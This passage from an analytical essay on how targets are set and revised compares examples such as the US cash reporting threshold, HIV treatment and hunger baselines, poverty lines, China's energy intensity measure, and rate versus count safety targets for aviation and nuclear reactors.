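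Sixty million is half of what FP2020 promised, but about a quarter more than the old trend would have produced. That margin is uncertain because the trend comes from the 2017 estimates. The programme seems to have sped up progress somewhat, though other things may have contributed, and the goal required a much larger acceleration.

A target based on each country's own prospects would have been less dramatic. A research brief from the Guttmacher Institute and the UN Population Division (2023) used projections for 131 low- and middle-income countries to set such targets for the share of women whose need for family planning is met by modern methods. Together the targets come to 83% in 2030, 5 percentage points above the level expected at the current pace. Because each target is a share, population growth alone can't bring a country closer to it.

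### The $10,000 cash report

An American bank must send a currency transaction report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Police and other investigators can search these reports for signs of money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 did not specify an amount. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has kept it since.

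By 2023, it would have taken about $72,880 to match the buying power $10,000 had in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The reporting threshold is still $10,000, equivalent to about $1,400 in 1972. Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, an increase of 62%.

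Inflation probably accounts for part of this increase, but GAO does not say how much. The number of reports has also been pushed up by software that is better at adding up a customer's small transactions, and pushed down by people paying by card more often. Applying different thresholds to the same year's transactions shows the threshold's effect more clearly. In 2023, a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of reports by 65%, to about 7.3 million. The inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut it by at least 90%, to 2.1 million or fewer.

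From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports that businesses filed in that period. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems, where GAO could not track their use as fully. FinCEN's figures imply that each report costs about $3.40, but some banks put the cost at $10 to $81. At 20.9 million reports a year, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion.

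Critics also object on privacy grounds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that inflation alone has increased financial surveillance every year, because the law covers transactions of ever smaller real value without any new decision by Congress.

### Why investigators want to keep the low figure

In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. They use the reports mainly as a database. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and may find an unknown bank account or the person who carried the cash. On this view, a large number of unopened reports is not a sign of waste, because any of them could be useful in a later search.

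Many criminals split their cash into deposits below the threshold to avoid a report. Splitting deposits for this purpose is itself a crime, and it gives banks a reason to report the deposits as suspicious. If the threshold were higher, criminals could deposit more cash without taking that risk.

According to GAO data, investigators in 2023 opened just over 3.4% of the reports on transactions above $50,000 and about 2.2% of those below, so larger transactions are somewhat more likely to interest them. But there are so many small transactions that a $20,000 threshold, while removing a lot of paperwork, would also have removed more than half of the reports investigators opened.

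How much agencies would lose depends on what else they could use. About 90% of agencies told GAO they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. Similarly, of the cases that the tax service's criminal investigation branch opened because of a financial report, about 9% began with a cash report from a bank or similar business and 89% with a suspicious activity report (IRS 2026). The branch nevertheless opposes a higher threshold and told GAO that the change would seriously damage its work.

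The evidence supports a higher threshold than $10,000, but not necessarily a return to the 1972 value. Computers have made reports of small transactions much easier to search than they were on paper, so a threshold that was too low to be useful in 1972 might be worth having now. GAO asked FinCEN to reduce the number of unused reports, either by raising the threshold or by exempting more low-risk businesses, but did not recommend a particular amount. Petrol stations and food shops, for example, generate many reports that investigators rarely open.

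### Proposals to change the threshold

The $10,000 threshold isn't tied to prices, so it stays the same unless someone decides to change it. Congress ordered the Treasury to review it by January 2022, but the Treasury had not reported as of July 2024. The European Union, by contrast, ties its user threshold for very large online platforms to population.

A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (U.S. Senate, 2025). Even $30,000 is only about 41% of the inflation-adjusted figure for 2023. A House committee approved a similar bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was considering higher thresholds (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*,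 2026). The rules FinCEN proposed that November concern checks on who owns a company and would not change the cash threshold (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

The threshold has gone down in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses there to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from September 2026 to March 2027. FinCEN wants the extra reports to trace the money of Mexican drug cartels. Unlike the national threshold, the order expires after at most 180 days, so FinCEN has to decide each time whether it still needs the lower figure.

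### Who bears the cost?

In India, poor people who would have a place in the grain programme under a current census go without it. Each of these 107 million people misses 60 kg of grain a year, a total of 6.4 million tonnes. They are hard to identify because no list of them exists. The central government would have to pay for the grain, so it spends less as long as the old figure stands.

American banks pay to prepare the cash reports, and their customers give up some privacy. Investigators get a larger database every year and pay little for it, so they have no reason to ask for a higher threshold. Unlike people without ration cards, banks have trade associations that can lobby for one.

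Missing FP2020's goal mostly hurt the partnership's own reputation, because a programme that had probably done better than the old trend was recorded as having achieved half of what it promised. The goal did not deprive anyone of contraception or force anyone to file a report.

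## What happens when the baseline is measured again or redefined?

When FP2020 changed its estimate of how many women had used contraception in 2012, its reported progress changed too, although nothing had changed in the clinics. Other agencies have made much larger baseline revisions. Some revisions corrected an error or adopted a better definition, while others made the target easier to reach but kept the familiar number.

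### HIV treatment in 2009

In 2006 the members of the United Nations committed to working towards universal access to HIV treatment by 2010. The agencies monitoring the commitment took "universal" to mean at least 80% of the people in need, so they had to decide who needed treatment.

Doctors decide this partly from a patient's CD4 count, the number of a certain type of immune cell in a cubic millimetre of blood, which falls as the infection progresses. In 2006 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended treatment below a count of 200. Its new guidelines of 2009 and 2010 raised the limit to 350, whether or not the patient had symptoms. WHO's *Towards Universal Access* (2010), a progress report written with two other UN agencies, counted 5.254 million people on treatment in low- and middle-income countries at the end of 2009. That was 52% of those in need under the old rule and 36% under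 the new one, which gives two estimates of the need:

5.254 million ÷ 0.52 ≈ 10.1 million

5.254 million ÷ 0.36 ≈ 14.6 million

The additional 4.5 million people had HIV before the rule changed, but the old rule told them to wait.

| | Treatment below 200 | Treatment below 350 |
|---|---|---|
| People in need, end of 2009 | 10.1 million | 14.6 million |
| Coverage, end of 2008 | 42% | 28% |
| Coverage, end of 2009 | 52% | 36% |
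| Patients required for 80% coverage | 8.1 million | 11.7 million |

Between two successive reports, the number of people on treatment rose by 1.2 million, the largest increase in any year until then, and coverage rose under both rules. But the main coverage figure fell from 42% in the report for 2008, according to South-North Development Monitor, to 36% in the next one. Someone who compared only those two figures would have thought that treatment was declining.

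The new rule was better for patients, because those who wait until their count falls below 200 have a much weaker immune system when they start treatment. WHO expected earlier treatment to reduce illness and deaths, and to save enough on hospital care to offset the higher initial cost. UNAIDS (2010), the UN's HIV programme, pointed out that people who start late also need more complex and expensive drugs.

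The heads of the three agencies wrote that only a third of people in need had access to treatment, whereas aidsmap's *5.25 million receiving ARVs by end of 2009* (2010) also reported that more than half of the people in most urgent need were receiving it. The second figure assumes that nearly everyone on treatment had qualified under the old limit. But 29 countries had already adopted the new limit by the end of 2009, so some patients may have started treatment with counts above the old one. If so, fewer than 52% of the people in most urgent need were receiving treatment.

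The new rule made the 80% target harder to reach, but the target would have been missed under the old rule too. UNAIDS's *Global HIV/AIDS Response* (2011) put the number of patients on treatment at the end of 2010 at 6.65 million. Even if the need under the old rule had stayed at 10.1 million, coverage would have been only 66%.

### The hunger figures of 2012

One of the Millennium Development Goals was to halve the share of hungry people in developing countries between 1990 and 2015. In 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which provides the figures, estimated that the number of hungry people had grown from 833 million in 1990–92 to 866 million in 2009. A year later, FAO (2012) revised these numbers to 980 million and 853 million, which turned an increase of 33 million into a decrease of 127 million.

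To measure hunger, FAO estimates how much food energy a country has per person and how unevenly people share it, then calculates how many get less than the minimum they need over a year. In 2012 it revised every part of this calculation. The table gives the effects in millions of people.

| What FAO changed | Effect on 1990–92 | Effect on 2009 | Effect on the change between them |
|---|---|---|---|
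| Population figures | +24 | −12 | −36 |
| People's heights, which determine how much energy they need | −21 | −27 | −6 |
| Food supply | +12 | −66 | −78 |
| Food lost before it reaches households | +111 | +125 | +14 |
| Statistical method | +23 | −33 | −56 |
| Total, as published | +147 | −13 | −160 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. FAO made the changes one after another, and a different order would give somewhat different effects.)

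Accounting for food losses changed the estimated number of hungry people far more than any other revision. FAO had previously assumed that all the food in its national statistics reached people's homes. It called its new estimates of the losses tentative because they came from rough regional averages. But including the losses raised the figures for both periods by similar amounts, so it can't explain why the trend reversed. About half of the reversal came from new food supply figures, and most of the rest came from changes to the statistical method and the population figures.

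The old method mostly kept the estimate of each country's inequality in food consumption fixed at a value from 1996. FAO then used household surveys to update these estimates for 37 countries, which had almost 70% of the hungry people in the developing world, and kept the old values for the others.

The revision also changed the target. FAO's *Undernourishment around the world in 2012* (2012) put the share of hungry people in 1990–92 at 23.2%, so the goal for 2015 became 11.6%. The earlier estimate of 833 million people was about 20% of the population, which would have meant a goal of about 10%. The share in 2010–12 was 14.9%, and FAO calculated that it would reach 12.5% in 2015 if the average decline of the past 20 years continued. FAO therefore described the goal as within reach if governments reversed the slowdown in progress that had begun in 2007–08.

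FAO had good reasons to revise its method. An intergovernmental committee on food security had asked for a review in 2010, and a meeting of experts in 2011 approved the basic approach but advised FAO to make more use of household surveys. IRIN's *How good is the new hunger data?* notes that critics had attacked the measure for years. The Hindu (2012) reported that FAO blamed flawed methods and poor data for its 2009 announcement that more than a billion people were hungry. FAO now believed that the recession had affected developing countries less than it had assumed, and that food prices had barely risen in China, India and Indonesia.

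FAO acknowledged two serious objections that the new method did not resolve. The method measures people's usual consumption over a whole year, so it can miss a family that goes hungry for three months when prices jump. The disappearance of the 2009 peak is therefore weak evidence that the crisis did little harm. The method also sets the minimum at what an inactive person needs, although many poor people do heavy manual work. FAO accepted that a higher minimum would produce very different numbers and trends.

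HuffPost's *Shrinking Commitments* objected that the goal itself had changed. The UN's Millennium Declaration of 2000 had promised to halve the share of hungry people in the whole world, but FAO measured the share in developing countries, where faster population growth makes the share easier to reduce.

### Halving the number or the share of poor people

The change of denominator was one of several changes to the target. At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, 186 governments promised to halve the *number* of undernourished people by 2015. The Millennium Declaration promised to halve the *share* of the world's people who were hungry or lived on less than a dollar a day. UN officials then measured progress only in developing countries, and from a 1990 baseline. In 2010, the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise* that these changes had quietly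 weakened the promise. His figures use the World Bank's poverty line of the time, $1.25 a day.

| Version of the promise | What governments would halve | Poor people in the base year | Poor people permitted in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1996 | The number, from 1996 | 1,656 million | 828 million |
| Millennium Declaration, 2000 | The share of the world's population, from 2000 | 1,665 million | 993 million |
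| The goal as the UN measured it | The share of developing countries' population, from 1990 | 1,813 million | 1,324 million |

A promise to halve a share permits more poor people as the population grows:

permitted number = ½ × number in base year × (population in 2015 ÷ population in base year)

Developing countries were expected to have 46% more people in 2015 than in 1990. Half of 1.46 is 0.73, so a cut of 27% in the number of poor people would be enough to halve their share of the population.

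Pogge had separated the steps seven years earlier in a lecture, *The First UN Millennium Development Goal* (2003), using the data then available. Halving the number of poor people from its 2000 level would have allowed 585 million poor people in 2015. Halving their share of the world's population instead raised this to 694 million, moving the base year back to 1990 raised it to 883 million, and counting only developing countries raised it to 937 million. The earlier base year made the largest difference. It also allowed the UN to count China's large reduction in poverty during the 1990s. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan could report that East Asia and the Pacific had met the 2015 poverty target in 1999, a year before governments adopted it.

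Pogge objected that governments kept speaking of "halving" poverty when the target no longer required as large a reduction. He did not object to using shares as such. The same goal can be stated either way: with 20% more people in the world, halving the number of poor people is the same as cutting their share by 58%.

One possible reply is that the 1990 base year was public. The UN economist Jan Vandemoortele (2002) stated it in *Are the MDGs feasible?* in June 2002. Another is that the choice fits Wood's point on Devpolicy that most of the targets extended earlier trends, since 25 years from 1990 would be a natural period for such an extension. But the Declaration itself never mentions 1990. It gives no starting year for poverty, and it promises to reduce deaths of mothers and young children from "their current rates", which supports Pogge's reading that the period should start in 2000.

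Pogge's comparison with Rome has its own weakness. Governments there promised to halve the number of *undernourished* people, but he applied this promise to the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty, a group that overlaps with the undernourished but is not the same. Project Syndicate's *Broken Promises* confuses the two, giving Pogge's 828 million as the limit for undernourished people.

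Pogge was right that the promise became weaker, but he did not show that the change in wording caused any deaths. He calculated that the weaker promise would lead to about 6 million more deaths a year than if governments had kept the promise of Rome. But nothing shows that they would have kept it if the wording had stayed the same. The weaker target did not slow them down much either, since the World Bank announced that developing countries had already reached it in 2010. (CROP, the research programme that published Pogge's 2010 paper, complained that the press treated the Bank's estimates as facts.) Wood found no evidence that the goals had done harm.

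### The $3.00 poverty line

A goal to reduce extreme poverty also depends on the income below which someone counts as extremely poor. According to *How world poverty is measured and tracked*, the number of poor people fell by 23% between 1990 and 2005 at the World Bank's $1.25 line, but rose by 2% at a line twice as high.

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (World Bank, 2025) explains the choice. The Bank converted the official poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into "international dollars", which allow for differences in the cost of living, and rounded the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, to $3.00. With the new line and other new data, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

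Inflation accounted for only a small part of the increase in the line. The old line used 2017 prices and the new one uses 2021 prices, and Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that inflation alone would have raised it to $2.38. At that level, the Bank's new data would show about 540 million extremely poor people in 2024, down from 692 million in the old data, because the new price data and household surveys raised the estimated incomes of the world's poorest people. But raising the line from $2.38 to $3.00 added about 277 million people, for a total of 817 million.

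Much of the improvement in measured incomes came from India. Its older surveys asked households about everything they had consumed in the past 30 days. The new survey asks about the past week for perishable food and the past year for some rare purchases, and it records more consumption. World Bank (2025) lowered the estimated number of extremely poor people in South Asia in 2022 from 186 million to 142 million, despite the higher poverty line, and raised the estimate for sub-Saharan Africa from 448 million to 559 million.

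The economist Michail Moatsos criticised the update in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (The India Forum, 2025). He pointed out that a commission led by Anthony Atkinson had advised the Bank to leave the line alone until 2030, but the Bank has changed it twice since. He also gave the Bank's estimates of poverty in India in 2011 under three successive sets of international prices: 22.8%, 16.2% and 27.1%. All three are for the same year, so changes in Indian living conditions can't explain the differences. Moatsos blames the method, because countries calculate their national lines in different ways and get widely varying results, so a few countries near the median can move the international line.

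The Bank replies that it followed the same rule as before. Poor countries had improved their surveys, found more consumption and raised their national lines to match. This defence is reasonable, because if a better survey records purchases that people were already making, keeping the old line would show a fall in poverty that never happened. The figure of 540 million may therefore be too low. But the new line may be too high for countries that still use the older kind of survey, so the Bank's count may also be wrong.

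The World Bank kept its goal of reducing extreme poverty to less than 3% of the world's population by 2030. Under the new poverty line, it projects a rate of 9% that year, so the goal is further away, though the world was already far from reaching it. A goal to halve the 1990 poverty rate would have become easier to meet, because the update raised the 1990 estimate by 6 percentage points, and therefore the target by 3, but raised the 2022 estimate by only 1.5.

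Smaller revisions continue. The World Bank later added another 22 million people to its count for 2024 because of new data, including a survey from Nigeria, and a new method for countries without data.

### China's energy intensity

In its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, China set a target to reduce its energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of economic output, by 13.5%. Early in 2024 the national statistics bureau reported that energy use had grown faster than the economy in 2023, but that energy intensity had fallen by 0.5%. Both could be true only because the government had changed the definition of energy intensity to exclude renewable and nuclear energy.

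China Dialogue's *How China Completely Redefined a Key Energy Target* (2024), by the energy analyst Lauri Myllyvirta, explains why this made the target easier. The new measure is the old one multiplied by the share of energy that comes from fossil fuels:

fossil energy ÷ output = (total energy ÷ output) × fossil share

Fossil fuels' share of China's energy use was 84.1% in 2020, and China planned to reduce it to 80% by 2025. This alone would lower fossil energy intensity by about 5%, even if China used as much energy per unit of output as before. To meet the 13.5% target for fossil energy intensity, it would then have to reduce its total energy intensity by only 9.1%. To require the same energy saving as the old target, the new one would have had to be 17.7%, since 0.865 × (80 ÷ 84.1) is 0.823.

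Myllyvirta considers the new measure better in most respects. The central government judges local officials partly by energy intensity. Under the old definition, a new solar farm did not help them, but now it allows them to add more industry, which gives them a strong reason to build clean energy. The government was open about the redefinition, presenting it as a step towards limits on carbon emissions and listing the new rule among its achievements in its annual development plan, but it did not raise the target to match.

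China was also far behind on the old measure. Total energy intensity had improved by only 0.6% a year since 2020, so it would have had to fall by about 12% in two years to meet the original target. Myllyvirta suggests officials may have wanted at least one target they could expect to meet, though he gives no direct evidence of this. The new definition required little in 2024. With 5% economic growth, that year's target of a 2.5% cut in fossil energy intensity still allowed fossil fuel use to rise by 2.4% (1.05 × 0.975 = 1.024).

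### How to tell a correction from a dilution

To judge a revision, it helps to know who decided on it, whether they also recalculated the target, and whether they still publish the old series.

| Change | Who decided | What happened to the target | Old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment rule | WHO | Stayed at 80% and became harder | In the same report |
| Hunger estimates | FAO, after governments asked for a review | Recalculated from the new baseline | In the same report, with the effect of each change |
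| Millennium poverty goal | UN officials who monitored the goal | "Half" stayed, but permitted more poor people | Anyone can recalculate the earlier promises |
| Poverty line | World Bank | Stayed at 3% and became harder | Still available, in 2017 prices |
| Energy intensity | Chinese government | Stayed at 13.5% and became easier | Can be calculated from total energy use and output |

The second question matters most. If the new target requires less than the old one, the change dilutes the target, even if the new measure is better. China could have avoided this by keeping its improved measure and raising the target to 17.7%. The HIV treatment target became harder to meet instead, so it would be unfair to blame the clinics for the drop in coverage.

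The first question is less useful. An organisation that revises its own results has an obvious motive to make them look better, but it often also has the data and the experts. FAO's revision made its goal look much closer, but its reasons were sound. A motive is a good reason to check the calculation, and the old series makes this possible. The statistics bureau reported that China's total energy use had grown faster than its economy, so Myllyvirta could tell that energy intensity had risen under the old definition.

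## As use grows, should a safety target limit the rate of accidents or their number?

China's energy intensity target limits energy use per unit of output, so the country can meet it and still burn more fuel as its economy grows. Safety targets stated as rates work the same way. If airlines fly more each year and have the same number of crashes per million flights, there will be more crashes. A target that limits the number of crashes rules this out, but the crash rate it allows falls with every additional flight, however safe flying already is. In the late 1990s, American officials set a rate target for airlines and a count target for private flying.

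### From a rate to a number of accidents

If the accident rate stays constant, the expected number of accidents (rate × exposure) grows in proportion to exposure, which may be measured in flights, years of reactor operation or queries to an AI system.

With very serious accidents, people often want to know how likely it is that there will be any at all. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident in a year, and so a 0.99999 chance of getting through the year safely. If accidents are independent and the rate never changes, the chance that two reactors both get through the year is 0.99999 × 0.99999. The chance that a fleet gets through *n* reactor-years is 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For rare events this is almost exactly e^(−expected count), where e is about 2.718, so:

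chance of at least one accident = 1 − e^(−expected count)

| Expected count | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 98% |

When the expected number of accidents is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one accident, so confusing the two does little harm. The difference becomes noticeable as the expected number approaches 1, and it keeps growing because the expected number can rise without limit while the probability stays below 100%.

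### The rate target for airlines

In 1996 a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island and a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida, killing 340 people in total. The transport secretary declared a goal of zero accidents. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore, then set a more modest goal. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called for a cut in the fatal accident rate "by a factor of five within ten years", or 80%.

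The commission set its target as a rate but justified it by the number of accidents expected. The accident rate had been low and flat for two decades, so more traffic would mean more crashes. Boeing projected that, at the existing rate, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. A second commission, set up by Congress, endorsed the goal that December and warned that the public would not accept so many accidents.

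GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) shows what the goal meant for American airlines. They had averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, or 0.037 per 100,000 flight hours, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected them to fly a little over 24 million hours in 2007:

at the old rate: 0.37 per million hours × 24 million hours ≈ 9 accidents

at the target rate: 0.07 per million hours × 24 million hours ≈ 2 accidents

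An 80% cut in the rate would therefore have reduced the yearly number of accidents by only about two thirds, from six to two, because growth in use would have offset the rest.

An accident rate also depends on how exposure is measured. The Department of Transportation measured accidents per flight hour, while the FAA measured them per departure. GAO preferred departures because most airline accidents happen during take-off or landing. If airlines fly longer routes, the rate per hour falls even if each flight is as dangerous as before.

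The airlines missed the target of 0.010 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures. The department's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives the 2007 rate as 0.022, more than twice the target. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the rate had fallen by about 65%, from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, but that is a fall of only about 56%. The department's document also mentions a 63% drop "in accidents", so the higher percentages may describe the number of accidents and not the rate.

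| Measure | 1994–96 | Three years to 2007 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | about 0.05 | 0.022 | about 56% |
| Fatal accidents a year (rounded) | 6 | 2 | about 67% |
| Deaths a year | 266 | 28 | 89% |

Deaths fell by more than 80% even though the accident rate did not. The official rate counts a crash that kills 200 people and a fall that kills one mechanic as one fatal accident each. According to Arkansas Online, the only fatal airline accident in the United States in the first nine months of 2007 was a mechanic's fall to the ground while closing the door of a chartered plane. GAO had noticed the problem seven years earlier. Of the airlines' 85 fatal accidents between 1988 and 1997, 12 happened on the ground and killed one person each. Preventing those 12 would have lowered the rate more than preventing the nine approach and landing accidents of larger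 aircraft, which killed 128 people.

A year before the deadline, FAA administrator Marion Blakey told FlightGlobal that the agency had long expected to miss the target and was looking for new ways to measure progress. From 2008 it tracked deaths per 100 million people on board, which the White House called a better measure of individual risk. The new goal was to halve this rate by 2025.

The new measure is better, but the first target was lenient. The FAA's *FY08 Portfolio of Goals* (2008) allows 8.88 deaths per 100 million people in 2008. With 800 million passengers, roughly what the FAA had once projected for 2007, that is about 71 deaths a year. The average for the previous three years was 28. The margin is partly excusable because one crash of a full airliner can kill more than 71 people.

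### The count target for private flying

General aviation covers most other civil flying, from gliders and small propeller planes to helicopters, crop sprayers and corporate jets. The FAA also included on-demand air taxis. This category accounted for 98% of America's fatal aviation accidents between 1988 and 1997, and averaged 380 a year in 1996–98. GAO projected 484 in 2007 if the rate did not improve, and calculated that an 80% cut would reduce this to 97.

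A committee of FAA officials and industry representatives set a target of 350 instead. Pilots' and manufacturers' groups had argued that an 80% cut was impossible without grounding the fleet, because pilots' experience varies so much. Some also feared that a firm goal would lead to more regulation. The groups also objected to any rate target because nobody knew how much private pilots flew. Airlines report their flights, but the FAA estimated general aviation's flight hours from a voluntary survey. The committee agreed not to use a rate until the data improved, so it chose a count for practical reasons, not because it cared more about total harm.

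GAO describes the target of 350 as "about a 20-percent reduction". The percentage depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Fatal accidents a year | Reduction needed to reach 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number in 1999 | 354 | 1% |
| Average for 1996–98 | 380 | 8% |
| Committee's projection for 2007 | 437 | 20% |
| GAO's projection for 2007 | 484 | 28% |

The 20% comes from the committee's projection. The committee took an average of 379 accidents from preliminary data and assumed that flying would grow by 1.6% a year for nine years, which gives 437. GAO's projection is higher because GAO used a newer FAA forecast of 2.2% a year.

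GAO thought the target too easy, since it required only four fewer accidents than in 1999. The interim target for the next three years, 379, allowed a 7% increase. This criticism is fair for the interim target but somewhat harsh for the final one. The FAA expected flight hours to rise from 29.9 million in 1999 to about 36 million in 2007, so meeting the final target of 350 accidents would have required an 18% lower accident rate.

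The target for the number of accidents therefore depended on a forecast of hours flown. FlightGlobal described it as a 20% cut in the fatal accident *rate*. If flying had grown as the committee assumed, that would have been just as accurate, because 20% fewer accidents than projected over the projected number of hours also means 20% fewer per hour.

But flying did not grow as expected. The FAA later tightened the target for 2007 to 331 fatal accidents, and the slightly revised count for that year was 313. AVweb's *NTSB Reports Substantial Drop In GA Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.19 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, apparently for 2007. The 1999 rate was 1.2. At a rate of 1.19, the forecast 36 million hours would have produced about 428 fatal accidents, far above the target. General aviation seems to have met its target mainly because people flew less than the FAA had expected, not because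 flying became safer per hour than in 1999.

This comparison is imperfect because the two rates may cover slightly different kinds of flying, and the FAA improved its survey in between. The mix of aircraft also changed. AIN (2008) suspected that piston planes, which have more accidents, were flying much less and turbine planes much more. Such a shift can lower the overall rate without making either kind of plane safer.

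The FAA then announced in a press release, reproduced in AviationPros' *FAA Exceeds Annual Goal for General Aviation Safety*, that fatal accidents had "declined by 5 percent this year", to an initial figure of 314. AVweb's *FAA's Fuzzy GA Math* found that the agency had compared 314 with the target of 331. The department's revised figure for the previous year was 299, so the number of fatal accidents had risen by 5%.

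In 2008 the FAA announced that it would replace the count with a rate the following year, to allow for changes in how much people fly. It could do so because it had enlarged its survey and made it easier for owners of large fleets to respond. These changes largely resolved one of the industry's original objections to a rate, that the data were bad.

### Reactor accidents

With nuclear power, planners have worked in the opposite direction, from an acceptable number of accidents to a rate. MIT's study on the future of nuclear power (2003) considered what would happen if the world's nuclear capacity tripled by 2050. Experts who model reactor failures put the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt, at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for American plants. The study expected 40,000 reactor-years of operation between 2005 and 2055:

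40,000 reactor-years × 1/10,000 per reactor-year = 4 accidents

It considered this unacceptable and wanted an expected count of 1 or less, about as many as the existing fleet would have. Dividing the permitted number by the exposure gives the highest rate that would do:

1 accident ÷ 40,000 reactor-years = 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year

A fourfold improvement would therefore have been enough. The study recommended a tenfold improvement, to 1 in 100,000, which lowers the expected number of accidents to 0.4 and the chance of at least one from 98% to 33%. Designers of newer reactors claimed to have already reached this rate.

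The extra margin seems wise, because the models may underestimate the risk. By the end of 2002, American plants of the main type had run for 2,679 reactor-years with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, there would be about 15 accidents in 40,000 reactor-years. A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it gives no reason to think the models overestimate the risk.

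John Deutch, a former US energy official who had also sat on Gore's aviation commission, did a similar calculation 23 years later. At a climate conference in 2023, 33 countries had promised to work towards tripling nuclear power by 2050, which would mean about 1,300 reactors. Deutch (2026), in *Non-Economic Matters Involved in Future Nuclear Deployment*, assumed that each would run for 60 years. He used a US regulator's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage with a large release of radiation, and concluded that there was an 80% chance of a serious accident. His assumptions give:

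1,300 reactors × 60 years × 1/100,000 per reactor-year = 0.78 accidents

This is the expected number of accidents, which he seems to have rounded and treated as a probability. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−0.78), or 54%.

Tripling the number of reactors would triple the expected number of accidents, but Deutch also supposed that it would triple the probability of having one. For today's 440 reactors, the same calculation gives an expected 0.26 accidents and a 23% chance of at least one, so the chance rises by a factor of 2.3.

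The confusion matters less than the choice of rate. Deutch counts three core accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Only the last two released large amounts of radiation. Two in 20,000 is ten times the rate he assumed, and would mean about eight such accidents over the new fleet's lifetime. The record includes old designs such as Chernobyl's, which nobody builds any more, so new reactors should do better. But Deutch expects up to two thirds of the reactors to be in countries without nuclear experience, and he himself calls the official estimate optimistic.

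The formula's assumptions are also only approximately true. In 2011 one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, so accidents are not always independent. If accidents cluster, the same expected number occurs on fewer occasions, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. The rate can also change over time, as operators learn from earlier accidents or plants age.

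### Is a rate or a count better?

A rate describes the risk that each user takes. A passenger is no worse off because a million other people are flying that day. If flights and accidents both double, twice as many people reach their destinations, each having accepted the same risk for the same benefit. A target for the number of accidents would penalize that growth. It would also reward an industry for shrinking, as probably happened in general aviation.

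A count target can discourage growth that saves lives. In 2007 about 1.4 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to the Department of Transportation's performance summary. At that rate, 700 people would die if 100 million people each drove 500 miles alone. If they flew instead, the FAA's 2008 limit would allow about nine deaths. The road figure is probably too high, because long drives are mostly on motorways, which are safer than average roads, and many cars carry more than one person. But even if the true figure were 70, flying would be much safer. A count target for airlines would include the nine extra deaths in the air but leave out the larger number avoided on the road. A limit on the number of reactor accidents has the same defect when a new reactor replaces a coal plant whose smoke kills people every year.

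The argument for rates is weaker when the people at risk are not the users. If a power company builds a second reactor next to the first, the accident rate per reactor-year stays the same, but the neighbours' risk roughly doubles, and they may get none of the extra electricity. The expected number of accidents near their homes matters more to them than the rate per reactor.

The number of accidents also matters when one accident can end the whole activity. Both aviation commissions worried about how many crashes the public would tolerate, and the MIT study warned that an accident could lead governments to close existing nuclear plants and stop building new ones. Deutch thinks an accident anywhere would probably shut down nuclear power everywhere for some time. History supports only a weaker claim. After Fukushima, Japan stopped all its reactors and Germany closed several, but France, China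 and the United States kept most of theirs running. An accident in one country can still deprive people in another of electricity from plants that had no accident, and a rate per reactor-year doesn't include that loss.

If a single accident would be so damaging, an expected count of 1 is a loose limit, since it leaves a 63% chance of at least one. To keep that chance to 10% over the 78,000 reactor-years in Deutch's example, the rate would have to be about 1 accident per 740,000 reactor-years.

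For airlines, then, a rate is the better target, preferably one that measures deaths per passenger. The case for limiting the total is stronger for nuclear power, but a regulator can't give each plant a share of one accident. It can require a rate, as the MIT study proposed, and derive that rate from the number of accidents that society will accept. To do so, it has to forecast how many reactor-years plants will operate. The study's rate of 1 core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years gives an expected 0.4 accidents over 40,000 reactor-years. To keep the expected number at 0.4 over 78,000 reactor-years, the rate would have to be about 1 per 195,000.

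## How should a forecaster estimate the chance that a fixed target will be met?

When a target is a share, a forecaster can be wrong about both the numerator and the denominator. Whether a health programme will cover 80% of a country's population, for example, depends on how many people it reaches and how many live there. It is best to forecast the two numbers separately, estimate the likely error in each, and then combine them.

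### The chance of reaching 80%

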